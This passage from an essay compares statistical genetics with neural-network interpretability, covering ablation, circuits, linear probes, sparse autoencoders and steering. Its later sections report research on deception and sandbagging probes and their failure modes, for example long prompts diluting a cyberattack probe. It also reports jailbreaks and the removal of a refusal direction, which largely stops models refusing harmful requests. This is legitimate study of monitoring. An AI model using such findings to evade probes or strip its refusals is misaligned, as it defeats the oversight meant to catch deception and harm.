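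This metaphor needs only a large number of small causes. An analogy that predicts something about neural networks also needs counterparts for the population, variant, trait and core gene. The population's counterpart has to be chosen first, because effect size and heritability depend on the population.

### Three possible populations

The population could be a set of prompts given to one network. It could also be a set of networks trained from different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights), or the checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run.

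| | Prompts to one network | Networks from different seeds | Checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One prompt | One trained network | The network at one step |
| What differs | Tokens, and therefore activations | All the weights | All the weights, each set derived from the last |
| Effect size | Change in a logit per unit of activation | Difference in behaviour between networks with and without a structure | Change in behaviour when a structure appears |
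| Heritability | Always 1 for a complete layer | Share of variance due to the seed | No clear meaning |

One possible population is a set of prompts, such as all subtractions of numbers up to 300, with the logit of "158" as the trait. Individuals can carry different alleles, but every prompt runs through the same weights, so only the neurons' activations differ. A neuron is therefore more like a gene than a variant, and its activation is like the gene's expression in one of many cells that share the same DNA. The best counterpart of a variant is a token in the prompt, because changing "68" to "17" is a discrete difference at a known position that causes all the differences in activation.

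With these pairings, the logit has the same form as the trait in Liu and colleagues' version of the omnigenic model, which adds up the expression levels of core genes:

logit = *μ* + *g*₁(*a*₁ − *ā*₁) + … + *g*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *ā*ₙ)

Here *a*₁ is the activation of neuron 1, *ā*₁ is its average over the prompts, and *g*₁ is the change in the logit per unit of activation. Unlike the genetic version, this sum has no error term, because the same prompt always produces the same logits. Heritability is therefore 1 by construction, and the network's complete state after layer 10 accounts for all the variance in the output, as does its state after layer 20. It is more informative to measure how much of the variance a limited set of neurons accounts for.

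Networks trained from different seeds are more like a population of organisms. If researchers vary both the seed and the training data, they can define heritability as the seed's share of the variance, which shrinks as the data sets become more varied. But these networks have no shared genome. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so neuron 7 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another. Researchers therefore have to define a "variant" by what it does, for instance as the presence of a certain kind of attention head.

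Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, has used seeds in this way. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, she describes looking for correlations between internal structure and generalization across training runs. She argues that if the two are correlated when only the seed differs, they are probably linked. This is close to a GWAS and has a similar weakness, because even though the seed is random, a seed that produces one structure may also produce others, and any of them could cause the behaviour.

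Sample size is another obstacle. By the power formula for a GWAS, a study with a threshold of *p* < 0.05 needs about 38 networks for a 50% chance of detecting a structure that explains 10% of the variance in behaviour, and about 384 if the structure explains 1%. Saphra says researchers rarely see more than one training run of a large model, so they can't use this method to find small effects in such models.

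Checkpoints avoid the matching problem, since neuron 7 stays neuron 7 throughout a run. But they are stages in the life of one individual, and almost everything about a network changes during training, so any structure that grows will correlate with any ability that improves. Saphra addresses this by looking at timing. One type of language model became much better at certain difficult grammatical concepts immediately after an internal structure formed. That is better evidence than a shared upward trend, although a single run provides only one such coincidence.

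Most interpretability experiments, including those on arithmetic, compare prompts to one network. Prompts are therefore the natural population for pairing the remaining terms.

### A component whose output never changes

Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of every number token on every arithmetic prompt. Its activation is constant, so it explains none of the variance in the output. But without it, every number would become about 20 times less likely relative to other tokens, and the network might stop answering with numbers at all. The neuron is like a gene that bones need to grow and that everyone carries in working form.

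Whether an experiment detects this neuron depends on how the researchers remove it. If a neuron has an average activation of *ā* with variance *V*, and each unit of activation adds *g* to a logit, the average squared effects are:

| Intervention | Average squared effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| Replace the activation with its average | *g*²*V* |
| Replace it with its value on another random prompt | 2*g*²*V* |
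| Set it to zero | *g*²(*V* + *ā*²) |

The first row is the variance that the neuron contributes, which corresponds to Fisher's 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² for a variant. When *V* is zero, the first two interventions have no effect, and only setting the activation to zero shows that the neuron matters. Mean ablation and activation patching are therefore closer to a GWAS than they seem, because their results also depend on how much the component varies in the chosen population. If the researchers added ordinary prose to their prompts, the neuron's activation would probably vary and they would find the neuron.

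A component's "effect size" depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the method of corrupting the input and the measure of the output, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

Conversely, a component can correlate with something relevant but contribute little. Some attention heads follow grammar closely, attending from a verb to its subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compared an intervention on four such heads with the same intervention on four random ones. Intervening on the grammatical heads had only a marginally larger effect on the model's preference between test words, but a significantly larger effect on a measure based on all possible next words.

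Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a more extreme example in Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene expression in about 30 million cells. Geneformer takes genes as input much as a language model takes words. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched known gene regulation, then tested how removing heads affected the model's accuracy at predicting which genes respond when biologists knock down another gene. Removing the top 50 heads did not significantly reduce accuracy (the AUC went from 0.704 to 0.701), whereas removing 20 random heads lowered the AUC to 0.697.

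Part of this result may come from how Kendiukhov measured accuracy. The attention patterns in layer 13 alone score 0.704, the same as the baseline. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, as expected if nothing after layer 13's attention could affect it. The heads that best match known regulation are probably concentrated in the later layers, so removing them may have had little chance to affect the score.

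### Correlated features and linkage disequilibrium

Features in a network are often correlated, as variants are. A feature for "Paris" and a feature for "France" tend to be active on the same prompts. If only one of them affects an output, both will still be associated with that output.

The correlations have different origins, however. A variant doesn't cause its neighbour, but features may be correlated because the things they represent occur together in text or because an earlier feature activates a later one. If researchers adjusted for the later feature, as geneticists do for a neighbouring variant, they could exclude from their estimate the path through which the earlier feature works.

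They can avoid this problem by switching off one feature and leaving the other alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, did so for 120 features in Geneformer and recorded which later features changed. Between 91% and 95% of the affected features were also on lists of features that tend to be active with earlier ones. Kendiukhov concludes that correlation and intervention confirm each other. But those lists included 89–95% of all the features in the layers concerned, so features picked at random would have overlapped almost as much. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether correlations in this network are a good guide to causes.

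### Circuits, core genes and screening off

The circuit for a behaviour is the obvious counterpart of a set of core genes, since the rest of the network should affect that behaviour mainly through the circuit.

Some behaviours have a very small core, at least when the units are whole layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how a trigger in the prompt makes a language model switch to French. The MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the effect, the attention heads in layer 17 for about 22%, and smaller contributions and interactions for the remaining 16%. With O'Connor and colleagues' formula for the effective number of variants, these shares give an effective number of about 2, compared with 3,600 for height. But each layer has many neurons or heads, so this is a bit like finding that a trait depends mostly on two chromosomes.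 A behaviour that looks monogenic at this level can still look polygenic when the units are neurons.

Boyle and colleagues' formal definition, by which the core must screen off the periphery and leave it with nothing to add about the trait, is harder to carry over. Every transformer satisfies it trivially. Let *h* be the residual stream after some layer, at every position in the text. All later layers work only from *h*, so

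*P*(output | *h*, everything earlier) = *P*(output | *h*)

By this definition, Llama3-8B has a core after each of its 32 layers, and each core contains everything the network will use from then on. Boyle and colleagues require the core to be the smallest set that screens off the rest, but in a network that set is the logits, and listing them doesn't explain how the network produced them. Geneticists don't have this problem because a trait such as height is not a gene, so it can't be part of the core. A useful core in a network must be both small and upstream of the output.

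High faithfulness also doesn't establish that the circuit screens off the output from the rest of the network. To test that, researchers would hold the circuit's activations fixed, alter the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes.

### A workspace as a core

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests very close to this one on Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They computed one vector for each token in the vocabulary by estimating how a small change in the residual stream affects the chance of producing that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They found that only about 25 of these vectors are meaningfully active at a time, and they treat combinations of that many as a workspace, which accounts for at most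 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

One test used 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate concept "spider". The researchers split the model's representation of the intermediate concept into the part inside the workspace and the remainder. Replacing the workspace part with that of another concept changed the answer to match in 61% of cases. Replacing the remainder, which holds about 85–90% of the variance, changed it in 28%.

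They then replaced the remainder again while holding the concept's workspace coordinates at their original values, and the figure fell from 28% to 6%. So about four-fifths of the periphery's influence passed through the workspace. The omnigenic model predicts this pattern for peripheral genes, but geneticists can't perform such an experiment on people.

The workspace qualifies as a core only for tasks such as reasoning and verbal report. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also decided where to break lines of text without using the workspace. A core limited to certain tasks is compatible with the omnigenic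 model, in which each trait has its own core genes.

The core genes for a given trait are also a fixed list, whereas the active vectors in the workspace change from one token to the next. In addition, the workspace is small only because of a limit on how many vectors it may combine, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary. Without that limit, the vectors might span the whole residual stream, and the screening off would be trivial again. The workspace is still a more plausible core than a complete layer, because a small part of the activations had most of the measured influence on the answers.

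### What an omnigenic network would look like

If a network were omnigenic, nearly every active component would have a non-zero effect on nearly every output. Taken literally, this is true of almost any transformer, because a neuron with a non-zero activation changes the residual stream, which changes some logit at least slightly. The omnigenic model also predicts that the many weak components together account for most of the effect, and this is the prediction worth testing.

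Some behaviours clearly depend mostly on a few components. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched the attention heads of language models one at a time and found that most had little or no effect on the answer. Patching a handful of the strongest heads together recovered most of the effect, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) classified heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a task. For both syntax and commonsense reasoning, nearly two-thirds were irrelevant. Which heads mattered depended heavily on the random seed. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were helpful or harmful with at least one seed. In the syntax and commonsense tasks, however, fewer than 5% were helpful with every seed in most models. This suggests that many different small groups of heads can perform the same task. A count of important heads from one analysis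 may therefore leave out heads that are important in another.

The most complete map of effects comes from Geneformer. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off each of the 4,065 active features in layer 5 and measured the response of features in three later layers. All but eight features had at least one effect that passed the threshold. The median feature affected 284 others, and the most influential affected 2,138.

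This is weaker evidence for an omnigenic network than it first appears. Nearly every feature affected something in the three later layers, but the average feature affected only 343 of their 13,824 features, or 2.5%, and hardly any affected most of them. The threshold also excluded weak effects, which matter most to the omnigenic model, and the study measured effects on other features rather than on the network's output.

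Each measurement used only 20 cells, so chance could have produced many apparent effects. However, Kendiukhov had earlier traced 30 features from the same layer using 200 cells and found similar numbers. Those features affected an average of 191 features in the next layer and 62 in the last, compared with 171 and 63 in the larger study.

The 72 "hub" features that Kendiukhov emphasizes each affected more than 1,000 others. They would account for only 11% of the 1.39 million effects even if each had affected as many features as the strongest one, so the counts don't support the paper's suggestion that information must flow through them as through a bottleneck. Influence in Geneformer is therefore spread much more evenly than in the yeast cross, where hotspots accounted for 90% of the detected trans effects.

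*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another pattern that appears omnigenic. In every model it covers, about half of the attention heads or neurons raised the measured behaviour and about half lowered it. Many small effects in both directions would produce this pattern, but so would measurement noise around zero. Researchers could easily distinguish the two by measuring every component on two separate sets of prompts, much as Boyle and colleagues checked weak height associations in new data.

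### Intervention, training and natural selection

The greatest practical difference between the two fields is that researchers can intervene on any part of a network, while geneticists mostly have to compare people who already differ. For example, switching off all 4,065 features in Geneformer took less than 18 hours of computing. Linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants, is therefore a fundamental obstacle in a GWAS, but when features in a network are correlated, researchers can experiment on them directly.

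The two kinds of system also come about differently. Natural selection keeps variants with large harmful effects rare, but a network has no population of competing alleles for selection to act on. Training adjusts all the weights of one network at once to reduce its errors, and it has no general tendency to remove a component because its effect is large. (Some training methods do discourage reliance on single components. One of them, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training.)

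Networks are a useful test case for the dispute between the omnigenic model and O'Connor and colleagues, because selection can't have hidden a network's most important components. If the effects of a network's components are still diffuse, dense connections are a more likely reason. *Representations in Motion* found concentrated effects, which shows that dense connections don't always spread effects out, but attention heads and genes differ in too many ways for this to settle anything about genetics.

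Saphra nevertheless thinks that interpretability should learn from evolutionary biology. Adapting a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, she tells Quanta Magazine that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. She thinks so because a finished network may contain vestigial structures, which developed early in training and no longer help. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though they look essential.

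She has a similar doubt about experiments on finished networks. Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French because the neuron handles French, or because it interacts strongly with many other parts. Looking at when the neuron and the ability arose can help distinguish these cases. Even if training isn't much like natural selection, her argument holds as long as a network's history leaves traces that its present function doesn't explain, and the image classifiers are evidence of such traces.

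### Effects that do not add up

Interactions between components complicate every pairing above. The table shows the effect of removing two components, A and B, from a network whose behaviour has strength 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
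| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either component is enough, experiments that remove one at a time will miss both. If both are necessary, each will appear responsible for the whole behaviour. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order of adding the components. It assigns 0.5 to A and to B in all three cases, but the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of components.

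Kendiukhov measured how far patching results in single-cell models depart from additivity. The calculation takes the total effect and subtracts the sum of the effects of single components:

*R* = total effect − (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

It then subtracts a margin for statistical error from the size of *R* to get a lower bound on the non-additive part. The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median was 72.5% of the total effect. Rankings of components by their separate effects were correspondingly unreliable. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the sample is small, and the models process gene expression, so the figure may be quite different in language models. The calculation ignores the sign of *R*, so it doesn't show whether the separate effects added up to more or less than the total effect.

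In the exhaustive study of Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed features in groups. Removing two together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, and takes the lack of combined effects larger than the sum as evidence that the network doesn't need several features to be present at once. The table above suggests the reverse, since removing two components does more than the sum of their separate effects when either one is enough, and less when both are necessary.

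A simpler explanation may also lie in how the study measured effects. For single features it used Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across cells. Suppose that two features have equal effects that add perfectly and vary independently between cells. Removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so *d* rises by a factor of only 1.41, which is 71% of the sum of the two separate values. The same calculation for three features gives 58%. If the study also used Cohen's *d* for the groups, figures of 74% and 59% are about what purely additive effects would produce.

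The evidence for non-additivity therefore varies in quality, and non-additivity may depend on the kind of component. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* found highly non-linear effects for MLP neurons but not for attention heads.

Switching off a neuron corresponds to knocking out a gene, but polygenic scores add up the effects of much smaller changes. Adding works for them partly because the changes are small. Similarly, the effects of small changes to a network's activations could be almost additive, even if the effects of ablation are far from additive.

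## Linear probes and steering: prediction and control without mechanism in networks

Raben and colleagues, who are geneticists, compare polygenic prediction to AlphaGo, a program built on neural networks that became superhuman at Go, although nobody can find a readable guide to the game in its millions of connection strengths. A linear probe is much like a polygenic score. It predicts a property, such as whether an answer is deceptive, from a network's activations, and interpretability researchers can build one without knowing how the network produced those activations.

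### Two weighted sums

A polygenic score and a linear probe have nearly the same formula:

polygenic score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

probe score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The *x*s are a person's allele counts, the *a*s are the numbers in the activation vector at one layer, and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression turns the probe score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means 95%. In both fields, researchers choose the weights that best fit a set of labelled cases, usually with a penalty on large weights.

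| | Polygenic score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Allele counts at up to millions of variants | A few thousand activations |
| Labels | A measured trait or a diagnosis | A category that researchers define |
| Training data | Often hundreds of thousands of people | Often a few thousand texts or fewer |
| Access to causes | Researchers can't alter people's alleles to test them | Researchers can alter any activation |

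Height is easy to measure, but researchers who train a probe for deception must first decide what counts as deception and find clear examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can therefore detect only concepts that researchers were already looking for.

The direction of causation is also less certain for a probe than for a genetic association. Being tall doesn't change a person's alleles, so reverse causation can't explain an association between the two. But researchers often average activations over a whole answer, and those activations partly reflect the words the network has already written. A deception probe may therefore detect traces of a lie in the text instead of whatever led to the lie.

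Finally, the number of non-zero weights is less informative for a probe than for a polygenic score. A polygenic score with 22,000 non-zero weights draws on 22,000 places in the genome. A probe usually gives weight to every activation, even if the network represents the property as a single direction, because that direction rarely lines up with one activation.

### A probe for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe to detect harmful requests. They used layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B, where the activation vector has 3,584 numbers. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public data set with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking text harmless, for instance by asking only how many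 words it contained.

The probe's perfect separation of the training examples is not evidence that it detects a real difference between the classes. With 3,584 weights and 4,046 examples, some choice of weights would almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly even if someone had assigned the labels at random. Geneticists face the same problem when they have more variants than people, so researchers in both fields test predictors on new cases.

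The probe achieved an AUC of about 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information about harmful intent, or about something that accompanied harmful intent in every data set. It doesn't show how the network extracts that information or whether the network uses it when refusing a request.

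### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues built this probe as a baseline. They wanted to know whether the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are supposed to correspond to single concepts, would generalize better. They distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can fit:

- noise, which occurs only in the training examples
- spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original kind of data but not elsewhere
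- true signal, which holds in new kinds of data too

A probe on the best single feature could not fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar data but worse than the ordinary probe on new data, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected a probe based on a few features to avoid many spurious correlations, because it would have to rely on the most relevant concepts.

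Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data. The team also considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It would then resemble a polygenic trait, which a few variants predict poorly, however well chosen.

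Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 data sets, with tasks from recognizing front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data. They did this once with only standard methods and once with autoencoder probes added. Under normal conditions, they chose autoencoder probes on 14 data sets, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test accuracy. Adding them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On eight data sets where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

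The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave autoencoder probes the whole text but ordinary probes only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 19.6% of data sets. When both had the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

They traced one failure to a single feature. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, so a readable label such as "mentions of living rooms" can be accurate on English text and still be too broad.

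Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether autoencoders find the right concepts, because even a perfect list of a network's concepts might not make a probe on a few of them generalize better. He also argued that a probe used only as a classifier doesn't count as interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. By the same reasoning, a polygenic score used only to rank bulls doesn't contribute to the biology of milk production.

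*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, provided a more direct test by using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. As in genetics, a model can explain much of the variance without identifying most of the underlying parts. But artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways, and the autoencoders' poor recovery doesn't make a simple probe any more informative about mechanism.

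### Correlated markers

The harmful-intent probe worked on new data, but many other probes don't. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe beat other methods by nearly 20 percentage points on held-out questions from the same set, but on eight other data sets it did about 10 points worse than asking the model to evaluate the statements.

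Retraining the probe on the new data can help diagnose such a failure. If the retrained probe works, the information was in the model's activations and the old weights were wrong. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on the model's honest and deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. Its AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two data sets about insider trading and 0.61 on one about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained directly on those three data sets reached between 0.87 and 0.95.

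To locate the problem, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into their 100 main axes of variation, or principal components. They used labels from the new data to search for the components that transferred best, but set the weights using only the role-playing data. Using only about 15 components raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set, and using about 14 raised it from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full probe, so a large weight was a poor guide to whether a component would be useful on other data.

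Polygenic scores lose accuracy across ancestries partly for the same reason, because many of their variants are only markers. A marker can even predict the wrong direction of effect if it accompanies the "tall" allele in one population and the "short" allele in another. Something similar apparently happened when Yoo and Skapars built a probe from the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the sandbagging data, but took the weights from the role-playing data. The probe did worse than chance on sandbagging, so some components must have had opposite relationships to deception in the two data sets.

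Yoo and Skapars could partly avoid this without labels from the new data. A language model described each component from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well the contrast was likely to generalize. A probe on the 19 top-rated components had an AUC of 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The study covers one layer of one model and one source of training data. Yoo and Skapars also did not intervene on any component, so the descriptions remain guesses about what the components represent.

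More varied training data can also help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes for Gemma 3 models failed because their training data were too narrow. Probes trained on several writing styles had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles not in the training data. But varied data help only with differences that researchers think to include, or similar ones.

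Variety helps less if "deception" covers several things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, though their tests on artificial data suggest it may be attainable when the type is known in advance. A GWAS that treats several diseases as one has the same problem, and the remedy for both is to separate the types.

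### Confounded labels

A probe can also succeed because of a flaw in the data. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because the harmless data set included questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a data set of human and AI-written texts. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a feature that responded mainly to punctuation could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.82.

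This is the counterpart of confounding by ancestry in a GWAS, and in both cases a larger sample from the same sources doesn't help. Network researchers can fix their data more easily than geneticists can, by adding harmless instructions and harmful questions.

Autoencoder features helped researchers find both flaws by letting them see what each feature responded to. The features may not have been necessary, since Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the punctuation problem by running an ordinary probe on a large body of text and checking which tokens scored highest. Smith and colleagues add that their comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the ordinary probe benefited from data they had cleaned with an autoencoder's help.

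Sometimes the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar data set, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. A probe trained on wrong labels partly learns to reproduce the errors, much as a polygenic score for depression would reproduce doctors' diagnostic habits.

### Changed context

Even a probe trained on clean data can fail if the same direction comes to mean something else. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and fitted a logistic regression to tell factual from non-factual answers. To summarize how well the direction separated them, they added up a margin over all the questions:

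margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The margin is positive if factual answers score higher. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. The direction might have tracked only which answer was appropriate, so they fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples in the training data.

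The new direction also reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation in which the model appeared to make claims about its consciousness and another in which it ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions related to the conversation. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the conversation gives the model.

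This resembles a change in an allele's effect between environments, as in the crossing curves of Lewontin's fruit flies. But a prompt can reverse a probe's meaning within a few exchanges, whereas people's circumstances usually change over years.

Longer prompts can also defeat a probe more simply, by diluting the scores of harmful tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 14% of short prompts asking for help with cyberattacks and 99% of very long ones. If each of 100 harmful tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average is +5 for the request alone but about −0.999 when the request is part of a 900,000-token prompt. Probes that use the highest-scoring stretch of text largely avoided the problem, as did training on long prompts. Polygenic scores don't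 have this problem because everyone has the same number of variants.

Retraining a probe on altered inputs does not always restore its accuracy. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten language models. On a set of simple statements, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96. The paper then altered the statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them, and trained new probes on the altered versions. Accuracy still declined as the statements became less like ordinary text, even with non-linear probes.

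Haller and colleagues conclude that the network's representation of truth is itself fragile. If so, better probe weights can't restore the lost accuracy, just as better weights in a polygenic score can't raise its accuracy above the limit set by the trait's heritability in a new population. Some of the decline may occur because heavy typos can make a statement hard for anyone to understand.

### Steering

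Steering is a way to change a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs:

new activations = *a* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction and *α* sets how strongly to push the activations along it. Researchers often take *v* to be the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, such as truthful and untruthful answers. They need to know what the examples in each set have in common, but not how the network uses the direction.

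In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find attention heads whose activations distinguish true from false answers, and then shifted the activations of those heads. This raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction for refusal in each of 13 chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

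Selective breeding closely parallels steering, because breeders can change a trait without knowing which genes they are selecting. But breeders can use only the variation their animals already have, and each step takes a generation. Steering takes effect immediately and stops when researchers remove the added vector. Researchers can also make *α* large enough to push activations far outside the range that occurred in training, where the network may produce nonsense.

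Both methods have side effects. Selection for milk yield has tended to reduce fertility in dairy cows, since many variants affect several traits. If two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.3 and equal genetic variances, then selecting on one trait until it rises by 1 unit should shift the other by 0.3 units. Steering follows the same arithmetic when the push is small. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the directions in which behaviours 1 and 2 increase fastest. A push of *αv* changes them by about

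*α*(*v*·*g*₁) and *α*(*v*·*g*₂)

If *g*₁ and *g*₂ have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, a push along *g*₁ that raises behaviour 1 by 1 unit raises behaviour 2 by 0.3 units. Li and colleagues observed such a side effect when stronger steering towards truthfulness made answers less helpful, since a model can avoid false statements by saying very little.

The best direction for predicting a behaviour may also be a bad one for steering. Suppose one activation equals harmfulness plus formality, and another equals formality alone. The best probe for harmfulness subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), which cancels out formality. But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises harmfulness by 2 and lowers formality by 1. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally formal on average, the difference between their average activations points along (1, 0),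 and adding that changes only harmfulness. This may help explain why a commenter on Smith and colleagues' results found, in an informal report, that probe directions classified well but did not work for steering, whereas differences between averages worked for both.

### From prediction to a causal claim

A high AUC justifies using a probe on inputs like those in the test. The harmful-intent probe could reasonably screen prompts similar to the 3,850 that Smith and colleagues tested, but its AUC doesn't predict how well it would do in a long role-play or against a new kind of jailbreak. A high AUC also doesn't support any claim about causes, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

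Steering intervenes on a network by adding a direction to its activations. If this changes a behaviour, and adding random directions of the same size doesn't, then the direction can cause the behaviour in the contexts tested. The effect may not hold in other contexts. Lampinen and colleagues report that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

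The experiment still doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. Steering strongly along it might produce the behaviour by an unusual route, much as a drug can lower cholesterol in people whose high cholesterol has nothing to do with the drug's target. Removing the direction is a better test of normal use. The refusal experiments included this test, and they are good evidence that refusal in those models depends on one direction. They don't show how the earlier layers detect that a request is harmful, which could involve one mechanism or thousands of heuristics.

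## Does interpretability meet the same limits as genetics?

The refusal experiments left open whether one mechanism or thousands of heuristics detect a harmful request. If it is thousands, interpretability may face its own version of Turkheimer's gloomy prospect, in which researchers keep collecting associations and never reach an explanation. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A network's behaviour depends on a very large number of weak mechanisms.
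2. No short description covers them all.
3. People can understand a system only through a short description of it.

If all three are true, researchers can still predict and steer networks, but they have only statistical summaries and no explanations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If that were possible, they add, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. They recommend spending less on the search for mechanisms.

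Some behaviours depend on many weak mechanisms, as arithmetic in Llama3-8B seems to, while others, such as refusal, depend heavily on one direction or a few attention heads. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, features for Jordan raise the probability of "basketball", and so do general features for naming a sport. That is far fewer than thousands of mechanisms, but they also concluded that a faithful description would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". The first premise is therefore plausible for much of what a large model does, with exceptions.

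### Which limits intervention removes

Geneticists face four separate limits, and being able to alter a network at will helps with some of them much more than others.

| Limit | In genetics | In a network |
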